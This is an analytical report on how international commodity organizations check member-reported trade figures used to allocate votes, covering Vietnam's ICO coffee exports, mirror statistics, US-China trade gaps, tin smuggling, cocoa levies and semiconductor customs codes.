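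Some of the 26.8 million bags may be Lao and Chinese coffee that should not count. Subtracting three million bags a year, roughly the combined output of Laos and China, would leave Vietnam with about 181 votes and Brazil with about 320. Even if VICOFA's argument about transit is entirely correct, it may explain only a small part of the missing votes.

The higher figure would also raise Vietnam's annual contribution. At £1,216 a vote, the increase would be between £110,000 and £123,000, depending on whether the calculation includes the 14 suspended exporters. That increase is more than five times the amount Vietnam asked the ICO to waive in 2021.

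### Choosing between two official figures

There is a legal case for VICOFA's figures, since establishing exports is one of the purposes of certificates under the 2007 agreement. A government could reasonably object if the Secretariat replaced its certificate data with statistics collected for another purpose. But a member that certifies only half of its coffee fails in its duty to certify all of it, and that failure reduces what it owes the ICO if the ICO measures exports by certificates.

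Other exporters had little reason to object to Vietnam's low export figure, because it shifted votes to them. The revision of September 2021 gave Brazil 14 more votes and Colombia four. Their contributions also rose, but the £32,402 cut from Vietnam's contribution was spread across 41 other exporters. The absence of objections is therefore little evidence that the figure was correct.

In practice, the Secretariat chose between the sources in 2020 and again in 2021, and members approved the results. In the autumn of 2022 the Council agreed on a more formal method, according to an ICO communiqué published by Comunicaffe. The three-step procedure applies when a member's data show a "critical" difference from other official data, either from the same country or from international sources. It can involve an independent third party from the United Nations system or another recognized statistical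 authority. The communiqué did not mention Vietnam or state how large a difference had to be to count as critical, but the description closely fits the Vietnamese case.

The procedure does not appear to have changed Vietnam's figures. In September 2023 the International Coffee Organization kept its low figures for 2019, 2020 and 2021 and added one of 16.9 million bags for 2022. Either nobody invoked the procedure, or those who used it accepted the certificates. The later rule that members must name an official source for corrections would not have settled the dispute, because Vietnam's customs service, statistics office and certifying agency can all claim to be official.

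An arbitrator could resolve much of the dispute by comparing the two sets of records shipment by shipment, since annual totals cannot show why the records differ. A customs declaration without a matching certificate might cover Lao coffee in transit or Vietnamese coffee that nobody certified, or the certificate might be missing from the chamber's database. The declared origin and the exporter's purchase records should usually show which explanation is correct.

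The 2022 agreement would weaken VICOFA's argument about transit, because Lao coffee that Vietnamese traders import and sell abroad would apparently count towards Vietnam's exports. The chamber's certificates don't cover those sales, so even a complete set would no longer be enough to calculate Vietnam's votes.

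## Checking exporters' figures against importers' records

Importing countries' records could help test Vietnam's coffee figures because the officials who compile them have no stake in Vietnam's votes. Customs in the importing country normally makes its own record of the coffee when it arrives. Economists use the term *mirror statistics* for a comparison of one country's recorded exports with its partners' recorded imports of the same goods. The ICO did something similar in the quota years when it matched the two copies of each certificate. Mirror statistics compare monthly or annual totals, so anyone can make the comparison from published data.

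Exporters' and importers' totals rarely agree, even when both customs services have done their work properly. Most of the work in comparing them is finding out how much of the gap has an ordinary explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose Honduras records $20 million of coffee exports to Switzerland in one year, while Switzerland records $30 million of coffee imports from Honduras. These figures and the adjustments that follow are invented.

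Most countries value exports at the port of departure but add freight and insurance to the value of imports. Import figures are therefore normally 5% to 10% higher, according to Phan and Nguyen in *Applying 'mirror statistics' in cross-border trade administration*. In this case, the shipping papers show that freight and insurance came to $2 million.

Shipping time also affects the totals, because coffee that leaves in December may not arrive until January. The Swiss total includes $1.5 million of coffee that Honduras counted the year before, and leaves out $0.5 million that was still at sea on 31 December. Correcting for both lowers the Swiss total by another $1 million.

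Swiss customs also classified as coffee $1 million of premixed coffee that Honduras had recorded under a different HS code. Finally, $5 million of the coffee went to a trader in Antwerp, who cleared it through customs and resold it to a Swiss roaster. Honduras recorded the shipment as an export to Belgium, while Switzerland recorded it as an import of Honduran origin.

| Adjustment | Amount ($ million) | Swiss imports after adjustment | Remaining gap |
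|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 10 |
| Freight and insurance | −2 | 28 | 8 |
| Shipping time | −1 | 27 | 7 |
| Product classification | −1 | 26 | 6 |
| Re-exports through Antwerp | −5 | 21 | 1 |

The last $1 million could be the Antwerp trader's profit, a typing error, coffee that an exporter undervalued to avoid tax, or coffee smuggled out of Honduras. It is a reason to ask for the shipping papers, but it doesn't prove fraud. Without the actual freight bills, an investigator would have to assume a rate, and anything from 5% to 10% would be reasonable, so the unexplained amount could be anywhere from $0.3 million to $1.6 million.

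Exporters' and importers' figures can match perfectly and still be wrong. Ferrantino and Wang (2007), in *Accounting for Discrepancies in Bilateral Trade*, point out that smuggling leaves no gap between the two countries' figures if neither country records the goods.

Some of these difficulties disappear if the comparison uses weight, which is the current basis for the ICO's votes. Freight charges and traders' profits don't change the number of bags, but they would matter under the 2022 agreement, which also bases votes on value.

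### Ports between the exporter and the importer

In the example, the coffee that went through Antwerp was easy to find because Swiss customs recorded where it was grown. If Swiss officials had recorded only the country that dispatched it, they would have credited the $5 million to Belgium. Honduras's exports to Switzerland and Switzerland's imports from Honduras would then both have been $5 million too low, so comparing them would not have exposed the errors.

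| What Swiss customs records | What the comparison with Honduras shows |
|---|---|
| Dispatched from Belgium | No gap, and $5 million of coffee that seems to be Belgian |
| Origin Honduras | A $5 million gap with no explanation |
| Origin Honduras, dispatched from Belgium | A $5 million gap, and a reason to look at Honduras's exports to Belgium |

When goods pass through a third country, its figures may not help reconcile the exporter's records with the importer's. Phan and Nguyen (2017), in *Mirror Study of Vietnam's International Merchandise Trade*, follow Vietnamese goods shipped to Germany through Rotterdam. Vietnam may record an export to either Germany or the Netherlands, and Germany may record an import from either Vietnam or the Netherlands. The Netherlands may record both an import and an export, or nothing.

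Economists call this the Rotterdam effect, and it is visible in Vietnam's trade in all goods for 2016. Vietnam recorded exports of $6.0 billion to the Netherlands, which recorded only $4.4 billion of imports from Vietnam. Germany recorded 64% more imports from Vietnam than Vietnam recorded in exports to Germany, and France 67% more. Phan and Nguyen attribute these gaps to goods landed at Rotterdam, but this can explain only part of them, because the Dutch shortfall was about $1.6 billion, while Germany and France together recorded $5.8 billion more than Vietnam did. The three countries' combined imports were still 28% above Vietnam's recorded exports to them, far more than freight would normally explain. Some of the goods may have gone through ports outside Europe. Phan and Nguyen tend to interpret Vietnam's own figures generously, and Nguyen worked in the statistics division of Vietnam's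 customs service.

Current coffee votes do not depend on whether a bag that landed in Rotterdam ended up in Hamburg, because the EU is a single member.

### Goods missing between Hong Kong and China

Much of the research on trade gaps concerns Hong Kong, a large *entrepôt*, or trading centre that imports goods mainly to re-export them. Hong Kong has its own customs service, so its records can be compared with mainland China's.

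Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's direct exports to China in 1998 with the imports that China recorded from Hong Kong. For each of the 1,663 products in their main sample, they measured the gap as the logarithm of exports minus the logarithm of imports. The gap was about 3% wider for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on the product.

Part of the missing trade had been relabelled. More of a product went missing when similar products carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers were declaring one as the other. In 1996, for example, tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between exporters' and importers' figures was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed. China introduced uniform rates in 1997, and the difference between those two gaps shrank to about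 3%. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for relabelling, they found no evidence that importers were hiding quantities overall.

The average gap across all the products was negative, meaning that China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as direct exports. Chinese customs had apparently recorded some goods that only passed through Hong Kong as imports from Hong Kong, and the sample had more than five times as much of this indirect trade as direct trade. The average alone therefore gave no sign of missing imports. The evidence of evasion came from comparing products for which importers had a strong motive to cheat with products for which they had little.

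Researchers could use the same approach on old coffee figures. If exporters inflated their returns in years that counted towards their quotas, the gaps between their figures and importers' should have changed in those years and changed back afterwards. This pattern would be better evidence of inflation than a gap in any single year, because ordinary causes of gaps, such as shipping time, would not be expected to follow the quota calendar.

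A second study, *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2007), examined why goods went to China through Hong Kong, using exports from 29 countries between 1996 and 2001. China charged the same tariff on direct and indirect shipments, so an honest trader saved no tariff by using Hong Kong. Yet for each extra percentage point of tariff, the share of trade that went through Hong Kong was 0.29 percentage points higher. At the average tariff of 19%, this comes to 5.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of all the indirect trade.

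The estimate of a quarter is probably too high. When Fisman and colleagues looked only at changes in the tariff on the same product over time, which rules out lasting differences between products, the effect fell to 0.11. That would account for about a tenth of the indirect trade. The case for evasion is still fairly strong, because the link with tariffs disappeared for products that nearly always entered China tariff-free. But the study relies on Hong Kong's records being accurate, and it could not have been done for an entrepôt that kept poor records or had a reason to hide its role.

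### American and Chinese figures

In 1991 the United States recorded $20.3 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $6.2 billion of exports to the United States. Most of the difference was Chinese goods sold through Hong Kong. A new gap then appeared that these sales could not account for, and by 2005 it was about $46 billion.

Ferrantino and Wang traced the gap between Chinese and American figures for China's exports to the United States by route, because both countries had recorded more than one location. Chinese customs asks exporters for the next stop as well as the country where buyers will use the goods. Unpublished American records show the last port before the United States and whether the goods cleared customs on the way. About four fifths of the 2005 gap was in goods that had travelled directly between the two countries. Most of the rest was in goods that had gone through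 third countries other than Hong Kong. The United States recorded $11.1 billion of Chinese goods arriving by those routes, and China recorded $459 million.

Textiles matched best of all the product groups. Ferrantino and Wang attribute this to the quotas on textiles, which gave both countries a reason to record the trade precisely. If they are right, coffee records from the quota years may also be more reliable than later ones, at least for coffee that went through customs legally.

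The two governments have tried to explain the gap themselves. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Second Phase Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade* (2012), written jointly with China's commerce ministry, works through the figures for 2010 much as in the coffee example:

| Step | Change ($ billion) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | | 81.7 |
| Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which only the US counts | −0.8 | 80.9 |
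| Higher resale prices for goods shipped directly | −22.1 | 58.8 |
| Goods sent through Hong Kong | −20.5 | 38.3 |
| Goods sent through other places | −17.5 | 20.8 |
| Shipping time | +3.1 | 23.9 |
| Foreign goods that China re-exported | +3.4 | 27.3 |

Two of the adjustments made the gap wider. The remaining $27.3 billion is only 7.5% of American imports from China, but a third of the original gap. The largest reduction depends on an estimate of how much middlemen had raised prices.

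The governments also agreed that the adjustments did not imply an error by either side, and neither changed its published figures. Two countries that only want to understand why their statistics differ can keep both figures, but an organization that allocates votes has to choose one.

When the two figures differ, a commodity body can't simply choose the importer's. Analysts often trust import figures more because customs officers pay closer attention to goods subject to duty, but the duty also gives importers a reason to lie. Exporters can have reasons to lie too. Ferrantino, Liu and Wang (2008), in *Avoidance Behaviors of Exporters and Importers*, found strong evidence that firms under-reported exports to Chinese customs to avoid value-added tax. The same firm, or two firms working together, can give a different value to each customs service.

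American customs used to record more imports from China than China recorded in exports to the United States, but China's figures have been higher since about 2020, according to The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump's Tariffs Last Year* (2026). In 2025 China's figure was $112 billion higher, the largest such gap so far.

Bloomberg's *China's $112 billion cargo gap shows record US tariff evasion* suggests that as much as a quarter of China's shipments avoided the tariffs, but this estimate treats the entire gap as evasion. The article also cites Federal Reserve research that attributed nearly two thirds of the gap in President Trump's first term to evasion, and some of the rest to Chinese tax rebates, which can reward exporters for overstating their sales. At two thirds, evasion would account for about $75 billion of the 2025 gap, but nobody has shown that this share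 still applies. Small parcels could also contribute to the gap, since the two countries have used different value thresholds for counting them.

### Rerouting that leaves no gap

The tariffs of 2025 also gave Chinese exporters a reason to send goods through countries with lower rates. Mirror statistics are poor at detecting this. Suppose a Chinese motor goes to Vietnam, where someone relabels it as Vietnamese and sends it to the United States. China and Vietnam both record the first shipment, and Vietnam and the United States both record the second. Each pair of figures matches, although the declared origin is false. For the same reason, mirror statistics would have missed Ugandan coffee that Kenya certified as its own.

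Researchers have therefore looked for countries that began buying more from China and selling more to the United States at the same time. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that direct trade between China and the United States fell 28% in the first ten months of 2025, while Vietnam's exports to Mexico rose 46%. It also cites a finding by Altana, a supply-chain data company, that the extra trade used existing routes and did not need new factories. That makes relabelling more plausible, but factories with spare capacity could also have increased output quickly.

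The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of such trade, from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year. It acknowledges that they use different definitions and that some of the shift in trade was legitimate. Its main chart shows China's share of American imports falling after 2018 while the share of more than 40 other countries rose. Those countries, which include Canada, Mexico, Japan, India, South Korea and the EU, together supply most American imports from outside China, so their share almost had to rise when China's fell.

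The Coalition for Prosperous America wants stricter enforcement, but its *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection* (2026) describes its own version of this comparison as a screening tool and its figures as upper bounds. Records of individual transactions are better evidence. According to Opportimes (2025), a Harvard Business School study used them to show that diverted Chinese goods accounted for part of the jump in Vietnam's exports to the United States, and documented cases of relabelling.

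### Using importers' records to check votes

To check an exporter's votes, the ICO would need to compare the country's total exports with the total that all importing countries recorded as coming from it. A wrong destination in the export records would not affect the result, but Honduran coffee that cleared customs in Antwerp and again in Switzerland would count twice. The ICO would have to subtract the EU's re-exports of Honduran coffee, and few countries publish re-exports by origin. Ferrantino and Wang found that Hong Kong recorded both the origin and the destination of its re-exports, while the United States recorded only the destination. Most EU countries had no easily available re-export data.

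The method's main advantage is that a government can't change another country's import records. To make a false export figure match, it would need help in the importing country. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) notes that governments have motives to falsify trade statistics, for example to hide trade that breaks sanctions. In the ICO, an exporting country and an importing country could both gain from inventing the same shipment, because they don't compete for the same votes, but they would have to invent a great many customs entries to gain a single vote. A more realistic danger is a trader who makes the same false declaration in both countries without either government knowing.

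Importers' records of origin are often unreliable, as the American figures for Ugandan coffee were in the 1970s. The ICO can reduce the problem by asking importing members to report both the origin and the country of dispatch. It would still need to check a sudden rise in "Kenyan" coffee against other evidence, such as the size of Kenya's crop.

The comparison also needs data from countries outside the ICO, which have no duty to report to it. The United States publishes detailed import statistics anyway, but other countries may report late or not at all. In Phan and Nguyen's data, Cambodia's imports from Vietnam are zero for 2015, although Vietnam recorded $2.4 billion in exports to Cambodia that year. Cambodia recorded imports of $1.7 billion in 2014 and $1.4 billion in 2016, so the zero is almost certainly due to missing data. Including it in a total would make Vietnam's exports look exaggerated.

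Partners that do report may leave out important details. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), a study of Russian shipping, found that partners' statistics confirmed a shift in Russia's trade towards the Pacific. But the statistics did not identify any Russian ports, and those from China, Japan and South Korea did not record whether goods came by sea, rail or road.

The unexplained 7.5% in the American and Chinese figures is a rough guide to the method's precision, though coffee measured by weight should match better than manufactured goods measured by value. An error of 7.5% in Brazil's exports would be about 3.2 million bags, or some 15 votes. For a country that exports less than about 1.6 million bags, the same error would change its total by less than one vote. Importers' records are therefore too imprecise to determine a large exporter's votes to within a few, but they could show which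 of Vietnam's two sets of figures is more accurate, since one is less than half the other.

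## Production, consumption and levy records in other commodity bodies

Votes in the International Coffee Organization (ICO) depend on international trade, so a false origin or destination can distort them. The International Tin Council instead gave producing countries votes for the tin they mined, wherever it went afterwards. The International Cocoa Organization counted exports, as the ICO does, but it also collected a levy on them, and the payments left a second record of the trade. Neither method accounted for trade hidden from governments, and tin smuggling in the 1980s shows how large that trade could be.

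### Counting tin at the mine

The Tin Council administered a series of agreements that began in 1956. It kept a *buffer stock*, a store of tin that its manager bought when prices were low and sold when they were high, and it could limit members' exports. The United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982) gave 1,000 votes to producers as a group and 1,000 to consumers. It gave each producing member five votes and divided the producers' remaining votes according to mine production.

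The agreement expressly excluded smelter output, which mattered because tin ore often crosses a border before it is smelted. *Tin Availability-Market Economy Countries*, a study by Bleiwas, Sabin and Peterson for the US Bureau of Mines, put Malaysia's 1983 output at 41,367 tonnes from its mines and 53,338 tonnes from its smelters. Much of the difference was probably foreign tin, since Malaysian smelters bought concentrate (ore with most of the waste removed) from Thailand, Indonesia, Australia, Burma, Laos and Africa. Counting metal exports would have given Malaysia votes for tin mined in other countries. Under the agreement's rule, Singapore, which smelted tin but had no mines, could not have earned any votes for production.

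Consuming members' votes depended on how much tin metal they had used over the previous three years. Metal that only passed through a country's ports earned it no votes, so the Rotterdam effect did not arise. But customs records do not show how much tin factories use, and scrap made the figures harder to compile. Bleiwas and colleagues thought that 10% to 20% of the world's tin might come from scrap, and found accurate statistics hard to get because some foundries melted old alloys and recast them. The agreement's starting table counted only newly smelted metal, so someone had to separate it from recycled metal. For the Soviet Union, the table used net imports instead.

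Producing governments had three months to report their own mine output. The Council could ask for more data, but a member could withhold anything whose disclosure it considered contrary to its essential security interests.

If some months were missing, the Council multiplied the average of the reported months by 12. This simple method could reward a late return. Suppose a country mined 1,000 tonnes a month for nine months and then, after a flood, 400 tonnes a month for three. Its true output would be 10,200 tonnes, but if it failed to report the last three months, the rule would credit it with 12,000.

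### What a tonne of recorded tin was worth

Production figures also determined how much each member could export when the Council imposed controls and how much it had to pay towards the buffer stock. Members therefore had an incentive to report high production to raise their export limits, but doing so would also increase their payments.

The six producing members mined about 145,000 tonnes in 1981. Each percentage point of that total was worth about ten votes. Under the tightest controls, which cut exports by 39.6%, it would also have carried the right to export roughly 880 tonnes a year, worth about $11 million at the Council's minimum price. It would have cost a member at most $1.9 million in contributions to the main buffer stock, and the member could expect some of that back when the Council sold the tin. A government that expected controls therefore had good reason to report as much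 production as it could. Governments could often anticipate controls, because the Council could declare them only when the buffer stock was at least 70% full.

The agreement limited this problem by ignoring production during control periods. Once controls began, the Council could not recalculate production shares until four consecutive quarters had passed without them. Otherwise, a member that obeyed the controls and closed mines would have lost votes to one that kept mining. A member's percentage also could not fall by more than a tenth in a year.

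Although the Council sometimes waited for controls to end before reallocating producers' votes, it reallocated them in July 1960 while export quotas were in force, according to *International Tin Council* (2009), a journal's summary of its meetings. Bolivia's share fell by 0.97 percentage points and Malaya's rose by 0.45.

### Smuggled tin

The Tin Council estimated that smugglers took about 16,000 tonnes of tin in concentrate out of Southeast Asia in 1983, around 15% of the region's production. Police and customs officers found smuggled tin in fishing boats, trucks, cars and the tubes of bicycle frames. Malaysian police seized about 135 tonnes that year, twice as much as in 1982 but less than 1% of the estimated total.

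Bleiwas and colleagues attribute the smuggling mainly to high export taxes, especially in Thailand, which made it profitable to sell ore secretly, and to export controls, which left some miners with tin they could not sell legally. Thailand's state offshore mining organization let small suction boats work its areas if they sold through its buyer, but the buyer paid low prices, which encouraged the crews to sell elsewhere.

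This exposed a weakness in counting at the mine, because thousands of small operators dug much of the region's tin and nobody could watch them all. Governments had their best chance to weigh ore when a miner delivered it to a smelter or paid tax on it. Thai tin, for example, counted as exported once the mineral resources department had certified its delivery and weight at a Thai smelter, or had issued an export permit. Ore sold to a smuggler's boat got neither a certificate nor a permit, and it was probably also missing from the Thai production return, although in principle the return covered everything mined.

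Singapore was the main known destination for the smuggled tin. Its annual tin exports rose from 1,000 tonnes in 1972 to 11,000 in 1982, and observers believed that most of it came from Thailand. Estimates of the smuggled concentrate reaching Singapore were lower, at 5,000 to 6,000 tonnes a year. Some of Singapore's exports may have been legal tin, or the estimates may have been too low. Neither figure accounts for all of the 16,000 tonnes.

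Smelters' published output would not have revealed the rest, even though smuggled concentrate has to be smelted before anyone can use it. Excluding tin of "unspecified origin", Bleiwas and colleagues' figures for the market economies in 1983 come to 156,525 tonnes mined and 156,253 tonnes smelted, a difference of only 272 tonnes. Yet the same production table has another 16,600 tonnes of unspecified origin, close to the Council's estimate of smuggled tin. Some of this may have gone to smelters in the Soviet bloc, which the totals exclude, or into smelters' unreported output. Smelting losses and changes in stocks could also hide part of it.

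The unspecified tonnage was 6,000 in 1981, before the controls. By 1983 it had risen by 10,600 tonnes, while the recorded output of Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had fallen by about 38,800 tonnes. If most of the unspecified tin came from those three countries, about a quarter of the apparent cut in their production was tin they still produced but that was no longer recorded as theirs.

Production also went unrecorded for reasons other than smuggling. Bleiwas and colleagues thought that Indonesia was adding tin to its stocks without recording it, and so produced more than it reported. The agreement limited how much unexported tin a producer could hold during a control period, which may have given Indonesia a reason not to report its stocks.

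Attempts to stop the trade ran into a problem of proof. The Dutch government asked the Billiton company to stop taking concentrate from Singapore for its smelter at Arnhem. The plant's director refused, arguing that nobody could tell legal concentrate from illegal. The Tin Council asked the London Metal Exchange to stop accepting two Singapore brands of tin, but the exchange declined. Appeals to Singapore's government, which began in December 1983, had produced no action by the time Bleiwas and colleagues wrote. Malaysia demanded better documents from anyone bringing concentrate to its smelters, but this could help only if the tin went there.

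### How many votes the smuggling moved

The 16,000 tonnes smuggled in 1983 probably had no effect on votes, because the Council ignored production during control periods. The vote table for July 1983 fits this explanation, since applying the voting formula to each member's 1981 output reproduces the table to within seven votes per country.

Smuggling before the controls could have mattered. The last column below assumes that all 6,000 tonnes of unspecified tin in 1981 came from Thailand, the most the country could have lost on these figures.

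| Producing member | Votes in July 1983 | Formula with 1981 output | With 6,000 tonnes more for Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 401 | 405 | 389 |
| Indonesia | 247 | 241 | 231 |
| Thailand | 216 | 215 | 245 |
| Australia | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Nigeria | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Zaire | 20 | 27 | 26 |

Thailand would have gained 30 votes, about half of them from Malaysia. Its actual loss was probably smaller, since some of the tin must have come from elsewhere. If the Council had instead used only 1983 output, and all 16,000 smuggled tonnes had been Thai, Thailand would have had about 301 votes with the smuggled tin counted and 195 without it. The rule excluding control periods therefore protected the vote table more than any effort to catch smugglers did.

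### The cocoa levy

Under the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1981), exporting members divided 100 votes equally and the other 900 according to their average exports over four years. Only countries on an agreed list could share the 900, and no member could have more than 300 votes in total.

The exporters' formula used gross exports and did not subtract cocoa that had come in from a neighbouring country, so beans smuggled over a land border and then exported openly would have earned votes for the wrong country. Importing members received credit for beans only net of re-exports, so a country that imported 200,000 tonnes and re-exported 50,000 was credited with 150,000. Cocoa butter and other products counted in full, even if they were later re-exported.

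Each member had to report its exports by destination and its imports by origin, so the cocoa organization could compare the two sides of the trade. It could also compare them with payments of the levy that financed the agreement's buffer stock, set at one US cent per pound of beans, or about $22 a tonne. Members charged the levy once, on first export from a member country or, for cocoa from a non-member, on first import into a member country. They did not charge it again on re-exports, so the levy total avoided the double counting that affects import statistics.

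Dividing the levy received by the levy rate gives the tonnage it covers. Suppose an exporter reports 100,000 tonnes of cocoa, but the levy account holds $1.98 million for that cocoa, enough for about 90,000 tonnes. The other 10,000 tonnes might be humanitarian shipments or high-quality "fine or flavour" cocoa, both of which could be exempt, or a payment might be late. If none of these explains the gap, the exporter may have reported too much.

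### Stamps as receipts

The documents came from an earlier cocoa agreement, which had both a levy and export quotas. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 3135/73 of the Council* (1973) reproduced its rules. Every certificate of origin for ordinary cocoa had to carry stamps matching the weight of the shipment. As with coffee, a bank held the stamps, but it released them only after someone had paid the levy or given a binding guarantee to pay it within three months. The stamps therefore showed that the levy had been paid or guaranteed, as well as helping to enforce the quotas.

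Cocoa stamps also covered more of the trade than coffee stamps did, because cocoa needed stamps whatever its destination, while coffee bound for non-members needed none. The original cocoa certificates reached London by much the same routes as coffee certificates, so the evidence for sales to non-members was again weaker, but at least a payment supported it.

Governments had 60 days to report each month's trade and until the end of February to report the year that had ended in September. Exporters also had to register their sales contracts with the certifying agency, which sent a list to London every month in a sealed envelope. The organization's executive director could open the envelope only when a question arose that required the evidence, and had to tell the member concerned. The sealed lists protected commercial secrets and made it difficult to invent an old contract after a dispute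 had begun. The executive director could also arrange to inspect the agencies' contract registers.

Importing countries could enforce the levy at the border. A British law of 1973 allowed import licences for cocoa to require proof that the levy had been paid or secured. Under the 1980 agreement, members again had to demand the documents for both exports and imports. A note in the Official Journal's *Economic and control rules of the International Cocoa Agreement 1980* (1981) set the threshold for stamps at 50 kilograms, exempting only very small parcels.

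The exemption for fine cocoa gave exporters an obvious way to cheat, since they could label ordinary beans as fine and avoid the levy. The export return could then show the correct weight even though the levy record was too low. The 1980 agreement required the Council to investigate if production or exports of fine cocoa rose sharply.

Missing returns had milder consequences than missing stamps. A shipment without stamps could be stopped at the border, but a government that failed to send statistics might only have to explain itself, and the Council could offer technical help. The voting formula used the latest four years with final figures, so a late return could keep an older year in the calculation, which might benefit a country whose exports were falling. The Council could suspend the votes of a member that broke its obligations, but only with two thirds of the votes cast on each side.

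### When a government pays the levy

The 1977 sugar agreement also charged contributions, which went to a Stock Financing Fund. Under the US Code's *Implementation of International Sugar Agreement, 1977*, the president could bar sugar that arrived without a valid certificate of contribution. American customs officers could therefore check whether the contribution had been paid, though they had no particular interest in another country's export total.

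A levy record is also more useful as a check when traders pay the levy and someone else produces the statistics. The Australian Government's *International Sugar Agreement Act 1978* allowed Australia to pay its contributions to the fund from general public revenue. To the extent that the government bore the cost, an exporter would have saved nothing by hiding a shipment. But the government would have had a reason to keep the recorded total down, and it also produced Australia's official trade statistics.

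Commodity bodies may have to keep such records for a long time. The International Sugar Organization's *ISA Agreement* of 1992 still gave its Council the task of winding up the 1977 fund. The 1980 cocoa agreement promised exporters any money left in the buffer stock, in proportion to the exports on which they had paid the levy. An exporter that had avoided the levy would have lost its share of that refund, but the refund was probably too distant and uncertain to be a strong reason to pay.

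### Net trade in rubber and timber

The natural rubber agreements of the 1980s and 1990s used net exports and net imports to divide votes. Subtracting imports is a sensible way to deal with a trading centre such as Singapore, which handled much rubber from neighbouring countries, but it makes the result very sensitive to errors. Suppose a country grows 20,000 tonnes, imports 500,000 and exports all 520,000, so its net exports are 20,000. If customs misses 4% of the imports, net exports appear to be 40,000, twice the true figure. Both gross totals could still look quite accurate to anyone checking them against partners' records.

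Votes in the tropical timber body depended less on trade. The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983) gave producing members 400 votes by region, 300 by forest resources and 300 by the value of net exports. A false trade return could therefore affect less than a third of the total, but an exporter could distort its return by understating prices as well as quantities.

Importing countries have often recorded more tropical timber arriving than exporting countries recorded leaving, notably for Indonesian logs around 2000. Illegal exports are one likely cause. A gap can also appear when countries measure logs differently, or when one classifies roughly squared timber as logs and the other as sawn wood. As with other rerouted goods, illegal logs that are given a false origin in a third country may leave no gap.

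### Production returns and payment records compared

Tin and cocoa make the clearest comparison because their organizations' rules set out both what votes were based on and how to handle incomplete figures.

| | Tin producers | Cocoa exporters |
|---|---|---|
| What earned votes | Mine production | Average gross exports over four years |
| Who reported it | Producing governments | Exporting governments |
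| What could check it | Smelter, tax and customs records | Importers' returns, certificates and levy payments |
| If figures were missing | Average of the reported months | Latest years with final figures |
| Main reason to hide trade | Export taxes and controls | The levy |

Counting tin at the mine worked well for legal tin that crossed a border for smelting, but much less well for illegal tin, because only the country that lost the ore was responsible for reporting it. Cocoa had more outside evidence, since traders, banks and foreign customs services all handled the documents. Its weakness was that the levy gave traders a reason to keep shipments out of the records.

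The incentive to under-report depended on the rate. The cocoa levy was 1% of the agreement's minimum price, so evading it would rarely have covered the cost of a smuggler's boat. Thai tin taxes were evidently high enough to make hiding ore in bicycle frames worthwhile. But even the cocoa levy gave exporters far more reason to under-report than coffee contributions do today. Hiding a tonne of cocoa saved $22, while a tonne of coffee adds about 17 pence to a large exporter's contribution.

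A levy payment is better evidence that the recorded goods existed than that no other goods were shipped, because few people would pay a levy on an imaginary shipment. A government that badly wanted votes might still pay it. If listed exporters together shipped 900,000 tonnes of cocoa a year, one vote would correspond to about 1,000 tonnes, and the levy on that would be $22,000 a year. Most governments could afford this, so payment alone would not have been enough to prove that the goods existed. The certificate returned by the importing country would have been harder to obtain for an imaginary shipment.

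## What customs data can and cannot show about semiconductors

The Tin Council could count tin where miners dug it up or where smelters refined it, and the choice moved thousands of tonnes from one country's total to another's. A semiconductor goes through more stages than tin, usually in several countries, so a body that based votes on chips would have more room for dispute over where to count them. Customs services already record chips, boards and servers at almost every border they cross, but their categories mix AI accelerators with ordinary computer parts. The country of origin named on the form also depends on which origin rule the importer follows.

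### From design to server

Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that sell many of the world's AI accelerators, design their chips and pay other firms to make them. They send the designs to the factory as files, so a large part of a chip's final price pays for work that never passes through customs on its own.

In *wafer fabrication*, a factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling on AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors, lists the steps: the fab deposits thin films on the wafer, prints patterns on them with light, etches the patterns, implants ions, polishes the surface, adds metal wiring and tests the result. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors.

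*Memory* comes from different fabs. Accelerators use stacks of fast memory chips, and South Korean companies make most of them.

In *packaging*, a plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, solders them to a base that connects them, fits a lid and tests them again. An accelerator's package holds the processor and its memory side by side, so after packaging, memory made in Korea and a processor made in Taiwan cross borders as a single product.

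In *server assembly*, factories mount the packaged chips on boards and put the boards into servers. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 18 computing trays with four accelerators each, plus power, cooling and network equipment.

### The codes that accelerators share

A shipment's HS code depends on how far the goods have got through these stages:

| Goods | HS code | Also covers |
|---|---|---|
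| Processor chips | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| Memory chips | 8542.32 | Memory for any device |
| Boards and other computer parts | 8473.30 | Parts for almost any computer |
| Servers and racks | 8471.50 | Gaming PCs and ordinary servers |
| Other computer units | 8471.80 | Units that fit none of the more specific codes |

Countries share the first six digits of a product's customs code and can add their own. The United States uses ten digits, but its codes still do not separate accelerators from other products. The GB300 rack's code is 8471.50.0150, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). Within four months the agency had put three much simpler products under the same code: gaming PCs from Canada (*The tariff classification, country of origin,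 and eligibility*, 2026), a server from Poland (*The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland*, 2026), and a small computer board from China (*The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*, 2026).

Customs data on boards also combine parts for different machines. Code 8473.30.1180, as quoted in an opinion of the U.S. Court of International Trade, covers parts "suitable for use solely or principally" with computers and some other office machines. International summaries use even broader categories. *ICT goods categories and composition (HS 2017)*, a list from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, groups computers with printers, copiers and cash registers.

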